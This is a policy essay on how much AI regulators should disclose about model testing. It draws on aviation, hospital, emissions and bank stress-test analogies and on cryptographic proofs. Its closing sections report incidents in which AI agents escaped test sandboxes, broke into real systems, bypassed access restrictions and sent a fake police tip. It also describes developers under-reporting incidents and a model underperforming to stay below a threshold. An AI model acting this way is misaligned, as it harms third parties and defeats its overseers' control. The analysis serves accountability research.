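NASA publishes what went wrong without identifying who made the mistake. Anyone can search its database of anonymised reports, and it also sends out a monthly newsletter and warns the FAA and manufacturers about urgent hazards. The entry "Heron: pass", by contrast, names Heron but leaves out what the test found.

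Many airlines also run their own programmes under agreements with the FAA. Each report goes to a committee with one member from the airline, one from the FAA and usually one from the employees' union. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA doesn't penalise the employee, though the committee can require extra training. The programmes don't cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. Protection from the FAA isn't always enough, because employees also fear their employers. The programme for American Airlines' pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union disagreed about discipline.

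NASA's system started with a few hundred reports a month and now receives several thousand, for a total of about two million. These numbers are strong evidence that people in aviation are willing to use the system, but weaker evidence that immunity and confidentiality made them honest. Air traffic has also grown, electronic forms are easier to file, and some pilots report mainly to protect their licences. NASA cautions that the reports are voluntary and mostly uncorroborated, so they can show that a hazard exists but can't measure how common it is. The system also covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparison group of similar pilots without it.

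### Three changes at once in Denmark

A 2001 change in Danish law allows a before-and-after comparison of reporting by air traffic controllers. Controllers had been reluctant to report their mistakes because they could be punished and journalists could obtain the reports. The new law made reporting compulsory, protected controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, and exempted the reports from the freedom of information law. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, 2003) describes the results at Naviair, the country's air traffic control company.

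Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from minor events that controllers had seldom reported. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other are a fairer comparison, and these rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Unless such events became about three times as common in Danish airspace, controllers had previously left most of them unreported.

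However, Denmark changed three things at once, and Nørbjerg had no comparison group either. Failing to report became an offence at the same time as reporting became safe. His figures can't show how much of the increase came from secrecy, and a government that copied only the secrecy might see a much smaller increase.

### Sicker patients in New York

One regulator that began to publish more is New York State, which collects data from its hospitals on heart bypass operations, including how ill each patient was beforehand. It uses the data to adjust the hospitals' death rates, so that a hospital doesn't look bad for operating on very sick people. The state began publishing the adjusted rates in December 1990, and a year later, after a newspaper sued, it released figures for individual surgeons.

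Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld compared the patient data that hospitals sent to the state in 1989 and 1991 in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995). The recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent, and the share with congestive heart failure from 1.7 to 7.6 per cent. Patients can't have become that much sicker in two years. A hospital that recorded more illness got a better adjusted death rate, so publication gave it a reason to look harder for illness or to exaggerate it.

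The comparison has no control group, and Green and Wintfeld couldn't tell exaggeration from better record-keeping. Hospitals may have overlooked real illnesses in 1989, when little depended on the forms. If so, hospitals reported carelessly because the results were secret, and publication made some of their reports more complete.

Unlike Denmark's controllers, New York's hospitals reported figures that counted directly toward a published grade. The two cases suggest that how a report is used affects its truthfulness at least as much as who can read it.

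### When the report decides a sale

In aviation's confidential programmes, people use the reports to learn, the reporter gets some immunity, and someone other than the enforcing agency receives the report or has a say in what happens to it. The FAA also has a programme for companies, which is a closer parallel to AI regulation. An airline that discovers its own violation and promptly tells the FAA can avoid a fine if it has stopped the violation and agrees to a permanent fix.

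| Channel | Who receives the report | What the reporter is spared | What the report can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NASA's system** | NASA, which has no power over licences | A fine or suspension for an unintentional violation | Warnings and research |
| **Airline programmes** | A committee of the airline, the FAA and usually a union | An FAA penalty | Training and new procedures |
| **Company self-disclosure** | The FAA | A fine, if the violation has stopped | A repair plan that the FAA must accept |
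| **A developer's report before release** | The regulator that decides on release | Nothing, unless the law provides for it | Refusal, conditions or a pass |

First, a pilot's report helps other pilots learn and has little effect on whether she flies next week, whereas Heron's report determines whether the developer can sell it. Every unfavourable detail could therefore cost the developer money, even if the public never sees it.

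Immunity remains only partly effective when the regulator keeps results to itself. Suppose Heron is already on sale and its developer realises that it skipped a required test. Correcting this would cost $10 million, and the fine for the violation is $30 million. Without immunity, the developer pays $40 million whether it admits the violation or is caught, so it will keep quiet unless it is certain to be caught. If the regulator waives the fine for developers that come forward, admitting the violation costs only $10 million, which is less than the expected cost of keeping quiet if the chance of being caught exceeds 25 per cent.

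Now suppose that Heron isn't on sale yet, and that an honest report would cost its developer a pass worth $200 million. The regulator can promise not to fine the developer, but it can't promise to release a dangerous model. The developer loses $200 million if it reports honestly and $230 million if it's caught lying, so the 
probability of detection has to be at least 87 per cent to keep it honest.

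The regulator could do better by giving developers time to fix the hazards they report. If the resulting delay cost a developer $40 million, and being caught hiding the hazard still cost it $230 million, reporting the hazard would be cheaper on average when the chance of being caught was above about 17 per cent. This works only for hazards that the developer can fix.

The Southwest Airlines case shows that such leniency can fail to protect the public even when a company tells the regulator the truth. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 of its aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but the airline made another 1,451 flights with those planes before it finished the inspections. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

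An independent recipient is hardest to combine with a decision about release. NASA can protect a pilot because it doesn't need to know who she is once its analysts have finished with her report, but a regulator has to know that a report is about Heron to decide whether Heron can be released. Anonymity would also be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often recognise a model from a description of how it failed.

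A government could collect reports of near misses and incidents through a channel separate from the officials who decide on releases. California's confidential incident reports come close, because they go to an emergency office that doesn't approve models. But the separation can't be complete. NASA doesn't keep a report confidential if it describes an accident or a crime, and a body collecting AI reports would need a similar exception if it learned of a disguise that defeats Heron almost every time. Developers would then have the least protection when reporting the hazards that the regulator most needs to know about.

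## Whether the test itself can stay secret

A regulator also has to decide how much to tell developers about the test. Developers who know the questions can prepare for those and neglect everything else. If developers know nothing about the test, they can't predict what the regulator will approve, and nobody outside the regulator can check that it treats every developer alike.

### Cars that recognised the test

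In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. Laboratories ran the test on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. When the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

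Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. After the scandal, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests it wouldn't describe in advance, but the legal limits stayed public.

A regulator can therefore hide its test and still state its decision rule in full. Heron's regulator could announce its pass marks and draw the requests from a set that nobody outside the agency has seen. The developer would know which decision follows from each pair of scores, but not which requests to train for. Secrecy is harder to defend when it covers part of the rule, such as the pass mark or the scoring formula.

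### Gaming and excessive caution

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether a bank regulator should reveal the models it uses to predict how banks would do in a crisis. A draft of the paper (Leitner and Williams, 2020) sets out the theory in detail.

A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator's model gives only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it doesn't bear the full cost to society if things go wrong. It passes automatically if it buys the safe asset, but if it buys the risky one, it passes only if the model's estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows. A bank that fails must replace the asset and bear a further cost. The regulator decides beforehand whether to show the bank the estimate.

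Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. A bank is equally likely to find a strong, a fair or a weak loan portfolio. A strong one is worth $10 million to society and a fair one $6 million, while a weak one does $10 million of harm. The bank earns $4 million from any portfolio it keeps and loses $6 million if the portfolio fails the test. A hard test passes 80 per cent of strong portfolios, 50 per cent of fair ones and 20 per cent of weak ones. An easy test passes 95, 75 and 40 per cent.

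If the bank can see the model's estimate, it buys any portfolio that will pass, including weak ones that the model overrates. Leitner and Williams call this *gaming*. With the hard test, society gains an average of (0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 10)/3, or $3 million.

If the estimate is secret, the bank buys only when its chance of passing, *p*, satisfies

4*p* ≥ 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.6.

With the hard test, the bank buys only strong portfolios. The gaming stops, but society also loses the benefit of the fair portfolios, and its average gain falls to $2.67 million. With the easy test, the bank buys fair portfolios too, because they have a 75 per cent chance of passing. It still avoids weak ones, and society's average gain rises to $4.67 million.

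Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, secrecy with the right pass mark is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose any mark. If something else fixes the mark, disclosure may be better, as it is with the hard test here.

The bank in this model doesn't report anything, but its purchase reveals some of what it knows. A bank that buys a risky portfolio while the estimate is secret must have some confidence in the portfolio, but if the estimate is public, the purchase shows only that the portfolio will pass.

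Secrecy works less well if failing doesn't cost the bank much. Suppose failure costs $2 million, so the bank buys whenever its chance of passing is at least a third. With a secret easy test, it now buys weak portfolios too. The regulator could make the test harder, but the harder test would reject half of the fair portfolios. The regulator does better to keep the test easy and tell the bank in advance when a portfolio has a top rating, one high enough to pass even the hard test, and otherwise tell it nothing. A bank that hears nothing knows its portfolio missed the top rating. A weak portfolio then has only a 25 per cent chance of passing, so the bank doesn't buy it.

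| What the regulator does | Average gain if failing costs the bank $6 million | Average gain if failing costs the bank $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveals every estimate, hard test** | $3.00 million | $3.00 million |
| **Reveals every estimate, easy test** | $3.33 million | $3.33 million |
| **Reveals nothing, hard test** | $2.67 million | $3.67 million |
| **Reveals nothing, easy test** | $4.67 million | $3.33 million |
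| **Reveals only top ratings, easy test** | $3.50 million | $4.00 million |

The published paper adds that some disclosure may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when a shortage of capital does little damage. Partial disclosure also requires a regulator that keeps its word, because once a portfolio has earned a top rating, the regulator would prefer to disclose nothing, to keep the bank cautious.

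An overly cautious AI developer might drop a feature that would help security engineers, or train Heron to refuse harmless requests. According to the theory, secrecy is better if the regulator can adjust the pass mark to prevent this. Heavy penalties are also better, because a regulator that could punish failure very severely could pass nearly everyone and rely on fear of punishment to keep out bad products.

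The case for secrecy weakens when firms differ greatly and the regulator must apply one pass mark to all of them. Suppose half the banks lose nothing by failing the test and the other half couldn't survive it. If the test is secret and easy, the first half buy everything and the second half buy nothing, so society gains $1.67 million on average, compared with $3.33 million if the regulator reveals every estimate. AI developers differ similarly, since a large company can survive one model failing but a start-up with a single product may not.

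### The Federal Reserve opens its models

From 2011, the largest American banks sent the Federal Reserve yearly plans for dividends and share buybacks, and the Fed announced whether it objected. In 2014 it objected to Citigroup's plan because of weaknesses in how the bank projected its losses, even though the bank's capital stayed above the minimum in the Fed's stress test.

The Fed also published each bank's projected losses and capital, so investors saw much more than these verdicts. It kept secret the models that turned a bank's data into those projections. This is nearly the reverse of Heron's case, where the marks are public but the scores are not.

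In 2020 the Fed replaced the numerical pass/fail decision with the *stress capital buffer*. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the buffer depends on how far a bank's capital ratio would fall in a hypothetical recession, plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would fall from 12 to 9 per cent and the dividends equal 0.5 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5 per cent on top of its other requirements.

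The buffer gave more banks an incentive to game the test. Under the old system, a bank far above the minimum gained little if the Fed projected slightly smaller losses. Now a slightly smaller projected loss lets a bank hold slightly less capital, until its buffer falls to 2.5 per cent, the lowest the rules allow.

For years the Fed described its stress-test models only broadly. From 2019 it listed the main variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but didn't reveal the full models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had argued in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the models missed. Leitner and Williams warn that even publishing the results for hypothetical portfolios could lead many banks to buy the same assets, because those assets' test results would be the easiest to predict.

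Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail unexpectedly. In December 2024, industry groups sued the Fed, alleging that the secrecy violated due process and the law on how agencies make rules. In a statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the plaintiffs also blamed the tests for unnecessary swings in capital requirements and more expensive credit. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects that outsiders can't check whether confidential models are accurate. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he argues that inaccurate models could lead banks to misallocate their money.

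In October 2025, the Fed yielded and published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. It also proposed to publish full documentation every year and to take public comments on major changes to the models and, before each year's test, on the imaginary recession. It expected outsiders to help improve the models and banks to plan better. The models were already public while officials considered whether to make the new process permanent through a final rule.

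In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first consider comments on the models. It approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* ("Fed passes stress test reforms 6–1") that from 2028, banks tested two years in a row will have buffers based on the average of both results. The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

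There is little direct evidence on who is right. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the tested banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any other since the 2020 reform. This is weak evidence of gaming, because the Fed had published the models only about two months before the end of 2025, the usual date for the balance sheets it tests. Banks also had less reason to game the test, since it couldn't change their buffers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the test mostly used the previous year's models. The first buffers based on models that take account of public comments are due in 2027.

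The evidence that secrecy makes banks too cautious is also indirect. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that uncertainty about future mortgage rules led banks to lend less. The study didn't examine secret stress-test models.

The Fed has defences that an AI regulator may lack. It collects detailed data about each bank's assets and can change the imaginary recession every year. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two sets of market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A bank that arranged its trades to survive one set could still do badly under the other. An AI regulator could similarly publish its scoring method, test each model on two unpublished sets of requests, and count the worse score.

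### Who has seen the American framework

The American government has not published its framework for testing AI models, and only some developers have seen a draft. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which included members from the left and right.

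The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the framework. In September 2026, the group reached an agreement with the administration and received redacted records. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group, and the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information.

Some of this secrecy has serious security reasons. A realistic test of cyberattack skills contains material that could help an attacker. Foreign governments could learn from a published threshold which abilities American officials find hardest to defend against. A developer that knew the threshold could also make its model perform just badly enough to stay below it. Even the procedure may contain sensitive details, such as where officials keep an unreleased model during the review, that could help someone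 steal the model.

These reasons are strongest for the test questions and the threshold, which the government has classified, and weaker for the rest of the framework. Officials could leave out the storage arrangements and still publish the deadlines, what information developers must supply and how they can challenge a decision.

Officials could keep a rule from customers and journalists and still preserve developers' incentive to report truthfully if they confidentially briefed every developer on the full rule. Such briefings would be hard to arrange for open-source developers, who are numerous and sometimes anonymous, and the more people officials briefed, the sooner somebody would leak the rule.

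Briefing only some developers combines the disadvantages of secrecy and disclosure. The companies that know the rule can prepare for it, while their smaller competitors have to guess and may be too cautious. The three companies that saw the draft may not have learned enough to game the test, since the thresholds were classified. But outsiders would need to see the draft to judge how much it helped those companies.

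Another proposal is to have independent assessors with security clearances examine the hidden threshold, confirm that officials applied it equally and publish only that conclusion. Everyone else would have to trust the assessors, and trusting an intermediary didn't work for the poet Goethe. He wanted to know how much a publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, 2026). The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

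### Proving facts about a hidden rule

Canetti and colleagues use cryptography instead of the lawyer. Their method lets an authority commit to a rule, prove facts about the rule and show that it followed the rule, without revealing the rule to anybody. The method relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a regulator rates models' cyber skills from 0 to 7 and has secretly decided that a model counts as covered from a score of 5. Adapting the simplest example from Canetti and colleagues, it could proceed as follows:

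1. Everyone agrees on two numbers drawn at random, here 2 and 3. They do all arithmetic modulo 23, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.
2. The regulator writes its threshold of 5 in binary, as 101. For each digit it picks a secret exponent, here 4, 7 and 2. It raises 3 to that power if the digit is 1, and 2 if the digit is 0. Since 3⁴ = 81, 2⁷ = 128 and 3² = 9, the remainders are 12, 13 and 9. The regulator publishes these three numbers.
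3. A developer reports that its model scores 1.
4. The regulator answers "not covered" and must prove that its threshold is at least 2. A three-digit binary number is at least 2 exactly when its first or second digit is 1. The regulator therefore proves that it knows a power of 3 that gives 12 or a power of 3 that gives 13, without showing which.

In the last step, the developer sends the regulator a random number as a challenge. A regulator that knew neither exponent would have almost no chance of giving a valid answer. In the general version of the method, the regulator sends the proof in a single message, without this exchange.

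The published numbers don't reveal the threshold. The first, 12, is the remainder of both 3⁴ and 2¹⁰, so the first digit could be 1 or 0. A regulator that knew both exponents could therefore cheat by changing the digit later. With a number as small as 23, anybody can find them by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find the second exponent. If the model had scored 6, the regulator could have used a similar proof to show that the threshold was no higher than 6.

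The method can also prove that a hidden rule rewards honesty. In another example, a seller sets one secret price for a 50 per cent chance of getting an item and another for the remaining 50 per cent. A buyer reports how much she values the item, and gets nothing unless half that value is at least the first price. Suppose the prices are $60 and $20. A buyer who values the item at $100 gets nothing if she tells the truth, because half of 100 is less than 60. If she claims to value it at $120, she gets the item for $80. Telling the truth is always the buyer's best choice if and only if the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove that this condition holds without revealing either price.

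A zero-knowledge proof gets around Grigoryan and Möller's impossibility theorem without contradicting it. A promise that honesty is best, on its own, leaves open every rule consistent with an opaque announcement, including rules under which developers could gain by lying. The proof excludes those rules, so developers know they can't gain by lying even though they still don't know the rule.

Even with the proof, developers don't know whether they will pass, so they may still be too cautious. The proof also doesn't show that a reported score is true or that the test measures anything dangerous. The regulator must settle its rule before committing to it and write it precisely enough for a computer to apply, so a standard such as "adequate safeguards" won't work.

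Repeated verdicts also reveal a hidden threshold. A developer that could choose which scores to report would need only seven verdicts to find a threshold on a scale from 0 to 127, because each verdict could halve the remaining possibilities.

The method is secure only as long as the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve. Canetti and colleagues expect powerful quantum computers to break the version in their examples, although cryptographers have developed alternatives. The researchers calculate that their examples need little enough computing power to run on a smartwatch. For ordinary users, they suggest software that independent experts audit, as they do the software that protects web browsing.

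### Catching a regulator that breaks its rule

Without such proofs, participants can detect violations only from what they see. Möller, studying matching systems, considers an authority that announces one rule and privately uses another. A participant can't expose the switch if what she sees has an *innocent explanation*, a set of reports from the others that would have produced the same result under the announced rule.

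For example, suppose Ann bids 100 for a painting in a sealed second-price auction, and the next-highest bid is 60. The auctioneer tells her it was 90 and charges her that. Ann can't object, because someone could have bid 90. If the auctioneer publishes all the bids, the person who bid 60 will notice the false one. Ann and the other bidders could also compare bids, but they may not know or trust each other.

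The same problem arises with pass/fail publication. Suppose Heron's regulator announces its pass marks but wants to help Kestrel, a competing model. Kestrel refuses 74 plain requests and 58 disguised ones, so under the rule it can't go on sale, but the regulator passes it anyway. If the register shows the scores, anyone can see that 74 is below the minimum of 80. If it shows only "Kestrel: pass", the public can't tell that the result is false, because 1,071 of the 10,201 possible pairs of scores would pass under the announced rule.

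Smaller favours are also invisible. The regulator could require monthly figures on misuse from Heron but not from Kestrel, and the register would list both as "pass".

Heron's developer can at least check its own result, because it knows its scores and the public marks. If the regulator wrongly fails Heron, the developer can complain, but it has to reveal its scores to convince anybody else. It can't check how the regulator treated Kestrel unless the two competitors exchange confidential results.

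| What is public | Who can see that the regulator was too harsh on Heron? | Who can see that it was too lenient with Kestrel? |
|---|---|---|
| **Marks and scores** | Anyone | Anyone |
| **Marks and pass/fail results** | Heron's developer | Only the regulator and Kestrel's developer |
| **Scores and decisions, but not marks** | Anyone, if a model with lower scores did better | Anyone, if a model with higher scores did worse |
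| **Pass/fail results only** | Nobody without inside information | Nobody without inside information |

Under pass/fail publication, the developers best placed to notice a violation notice only the violations that hurt them. A developer that benefits from favouritism has no reason to report it. If others suspect favouritism, they may doubt that the regulator will follow its announced rule when it reads their own reports. If they do, they can no longer be sure that honesty is their best strategy, even though the full rule is public.

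Cryptography could make a bare "pass" easier to check. The regulator could commit to Heron's scores as it would to a hidden threshold, and let the developer confirm in private that they are correct. It could then publish a proof that the scores meet the pass marks. The public would learn that the verdict follows from the rule without seeing the scores. But if the regulator entered false scores for Kestrel and Kestrel's developer confirmed them, the proof would still be valid, and only a fresh test of the model could expose the false scores.

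## Whether a false report about an AI model would be caught

The fine needed to deter false reports depends on the probability of detecting them, which nobody has measured for AI because researchers can count only the failures that came to light. Recent cases do show who tends to find which kinds of failures, and what they need to find them.

### Who could find out

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it needs | What it loses if the public sees only "pass" |
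|---|---|---|---|
| **The regulator's own tests** | Inflated scores and common kinds of dangerous behaviour | The model without its safeguards, and skilled testers | Nothing |
| **Outside evaluators** | Weak tests and discarded results | Internal records, time, and freedom to publish | Public pressure on the developer to act |
| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden results, hidden incidents and cancelled tests | Legal protection | A public claim that an employee could recognise as false |
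| **Users and researchers after release** | Scores that don't fit the released model, and broken promises | Published scores, methods and safety policies | Nearly everything |
| **Incidents** | Hazards that nobody tested for or that the developer left out | A victim who notices and can trace the cause | A claim to compare with what happened |

Government testers don't have to rely on anything the developer reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they usually did at the time, and the model ran without its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

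Testers would almost certainly catch behaviour that common, since even ten runs would show it at least once about 90 per cent of the time. But if it happened in one run in 1,000, 43 runs would show it only 4 per cent of the time. A developer runs its models far more often than any regulator does, so it may know about rare hazards that official tests will probably miss. Testing a model also cannot reveal an incident that happened inside the company months earlier.

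Outside evaluators could look for such incidents, but the developer decides what they see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and others, 2026) reports that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves and helped to fund some of the outside evaluators.

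Giving outsiders wider access can expose more problems, even before they have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It then arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth case in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe.

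Employees can reveal things that don't appear in any transcript, such as a red-team exercise that a manager cut short. The Brookings Institution describes the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 as a way to get early warnings from inside the companies. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer with other duties who saw Heron's discarded scores.

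Suppose 20 people know about a false report and each has a 2 per cent chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 33 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because they all fear the same employer. Pass/fail publication also makes it harder for staff to recognise a false report. An engineer who measured Heron's refusals at 61 would recognise a published score of 76 as false, but if the register showed only "pass", she would first have to see the confidential report.

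After a model's release, outsiders can compare what the company does with what it has published. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI released a coding model in breach of a safety policy it had just issued. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog group, spotted the breach, and company documents supported its finding.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known AI incident of 2026 was discovered because the victim noticed it. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when their safety filters were off. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

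According to KQED, California's reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI could therefore have left the attack out of its reports to the state without breaking that duty.

OpenAI's public account of the attack prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's first three cases might otherwise have stayed in its files. A register that listed only a "pass" or "fail" for OpenAI's model would have given Anthropic no reason to look.

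In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If that is right, the public knew of at most a third of them.

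Investigators got the larger number only after the attack had become public and they had begun a formal investigation. Even then, the state alleges, OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the July incident didn't affect customer data, whereas Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The two companies may mean different customers, but readers can see the apparent discrepancy only because both published an account.

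The state has asked for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants together. It has also asked for restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost OpenAI far more.

### After someone finds a problem

A developer has little to fear from being caught if nothing happens afterwards. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after outsiders reported a hazard. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers judged that 211 of the findings were adverse, concerned an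 identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

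The 86 per cent figure overstates how often companies did nothing. The study counted a response only if it was public and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding, so a developer that quietly fixed a jailbreak would be recorded as having ignored the finding. The figure for binding action is less prone to this error, because governments rarely restrict a company in secret.

These findings concern hazards rather than false reports. They still suggest that the earlier formula makes the current system look better than it is, because the formula assumes that a developer is always penalised when caught. If outsiders caught 60 per cent of false reports and authorities acted on one in five of those, developers would face a penalty for only 12 per cent of false reports. The researchers could also trace a company's response only where the evaluators had publicly identified the model or its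 developer, which Britain's pooled report mostly doesn't do.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They conclude that the state still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

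Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is more critical of the same law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits that description better, since the attorney general investigated hard but only after the news showed him where to look.

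### What published detail exposed

Three further disputes show what outsiders can do with the details that companies publish, and where those details run out.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their position on its leaderboard. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few favoured developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes instead of half.

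That gain comes partly from choosing a better model and partly from luck. The researchers entered several private versions on the real site and found that a developer could gain even when the versions were identical or nearly so. The same would happen with Heron if its developer ran ten tests of 100 new disguised requests each. If Heron's true refusal rate on such requests is 61 per cent, the best of the ten scores will average between 68 and 69 per cent.

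The Arena's operators disputed the findings and said that every developer was free to submit more models. None of the published scores was false, but the scores alone didn't reveal the practice, so the researchers had to gather data on the private versions and run their own experiments. Readers needed to know the number of attempts, which neither an exact score nor a "pass" would have shown.

The second dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI classified the model as having high cyber risk. Its safety framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

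Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests that this model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

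The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public decision on the allegation is known. In September the Midas Project made another allegation. OpenAI had promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and cited a separate framework it had used to assess the models. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control.

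In both cases outsiders compared two documents that OpenAI had published. If the public had seen only "pass", outsiders would have had nothing to compare, and OpenAI would never have had to explain its reading of the framework. In the February case, outsiders caught the discrepancy within days but couldn't establish that it was a violation, which shows how much vague wording can protect a developer that writes its own rules.

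In the third case, outsiders found nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described how Claude had, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to American government agencies, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee to access. Anthropic said that the impact was minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

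On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police told Associated Press that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay.

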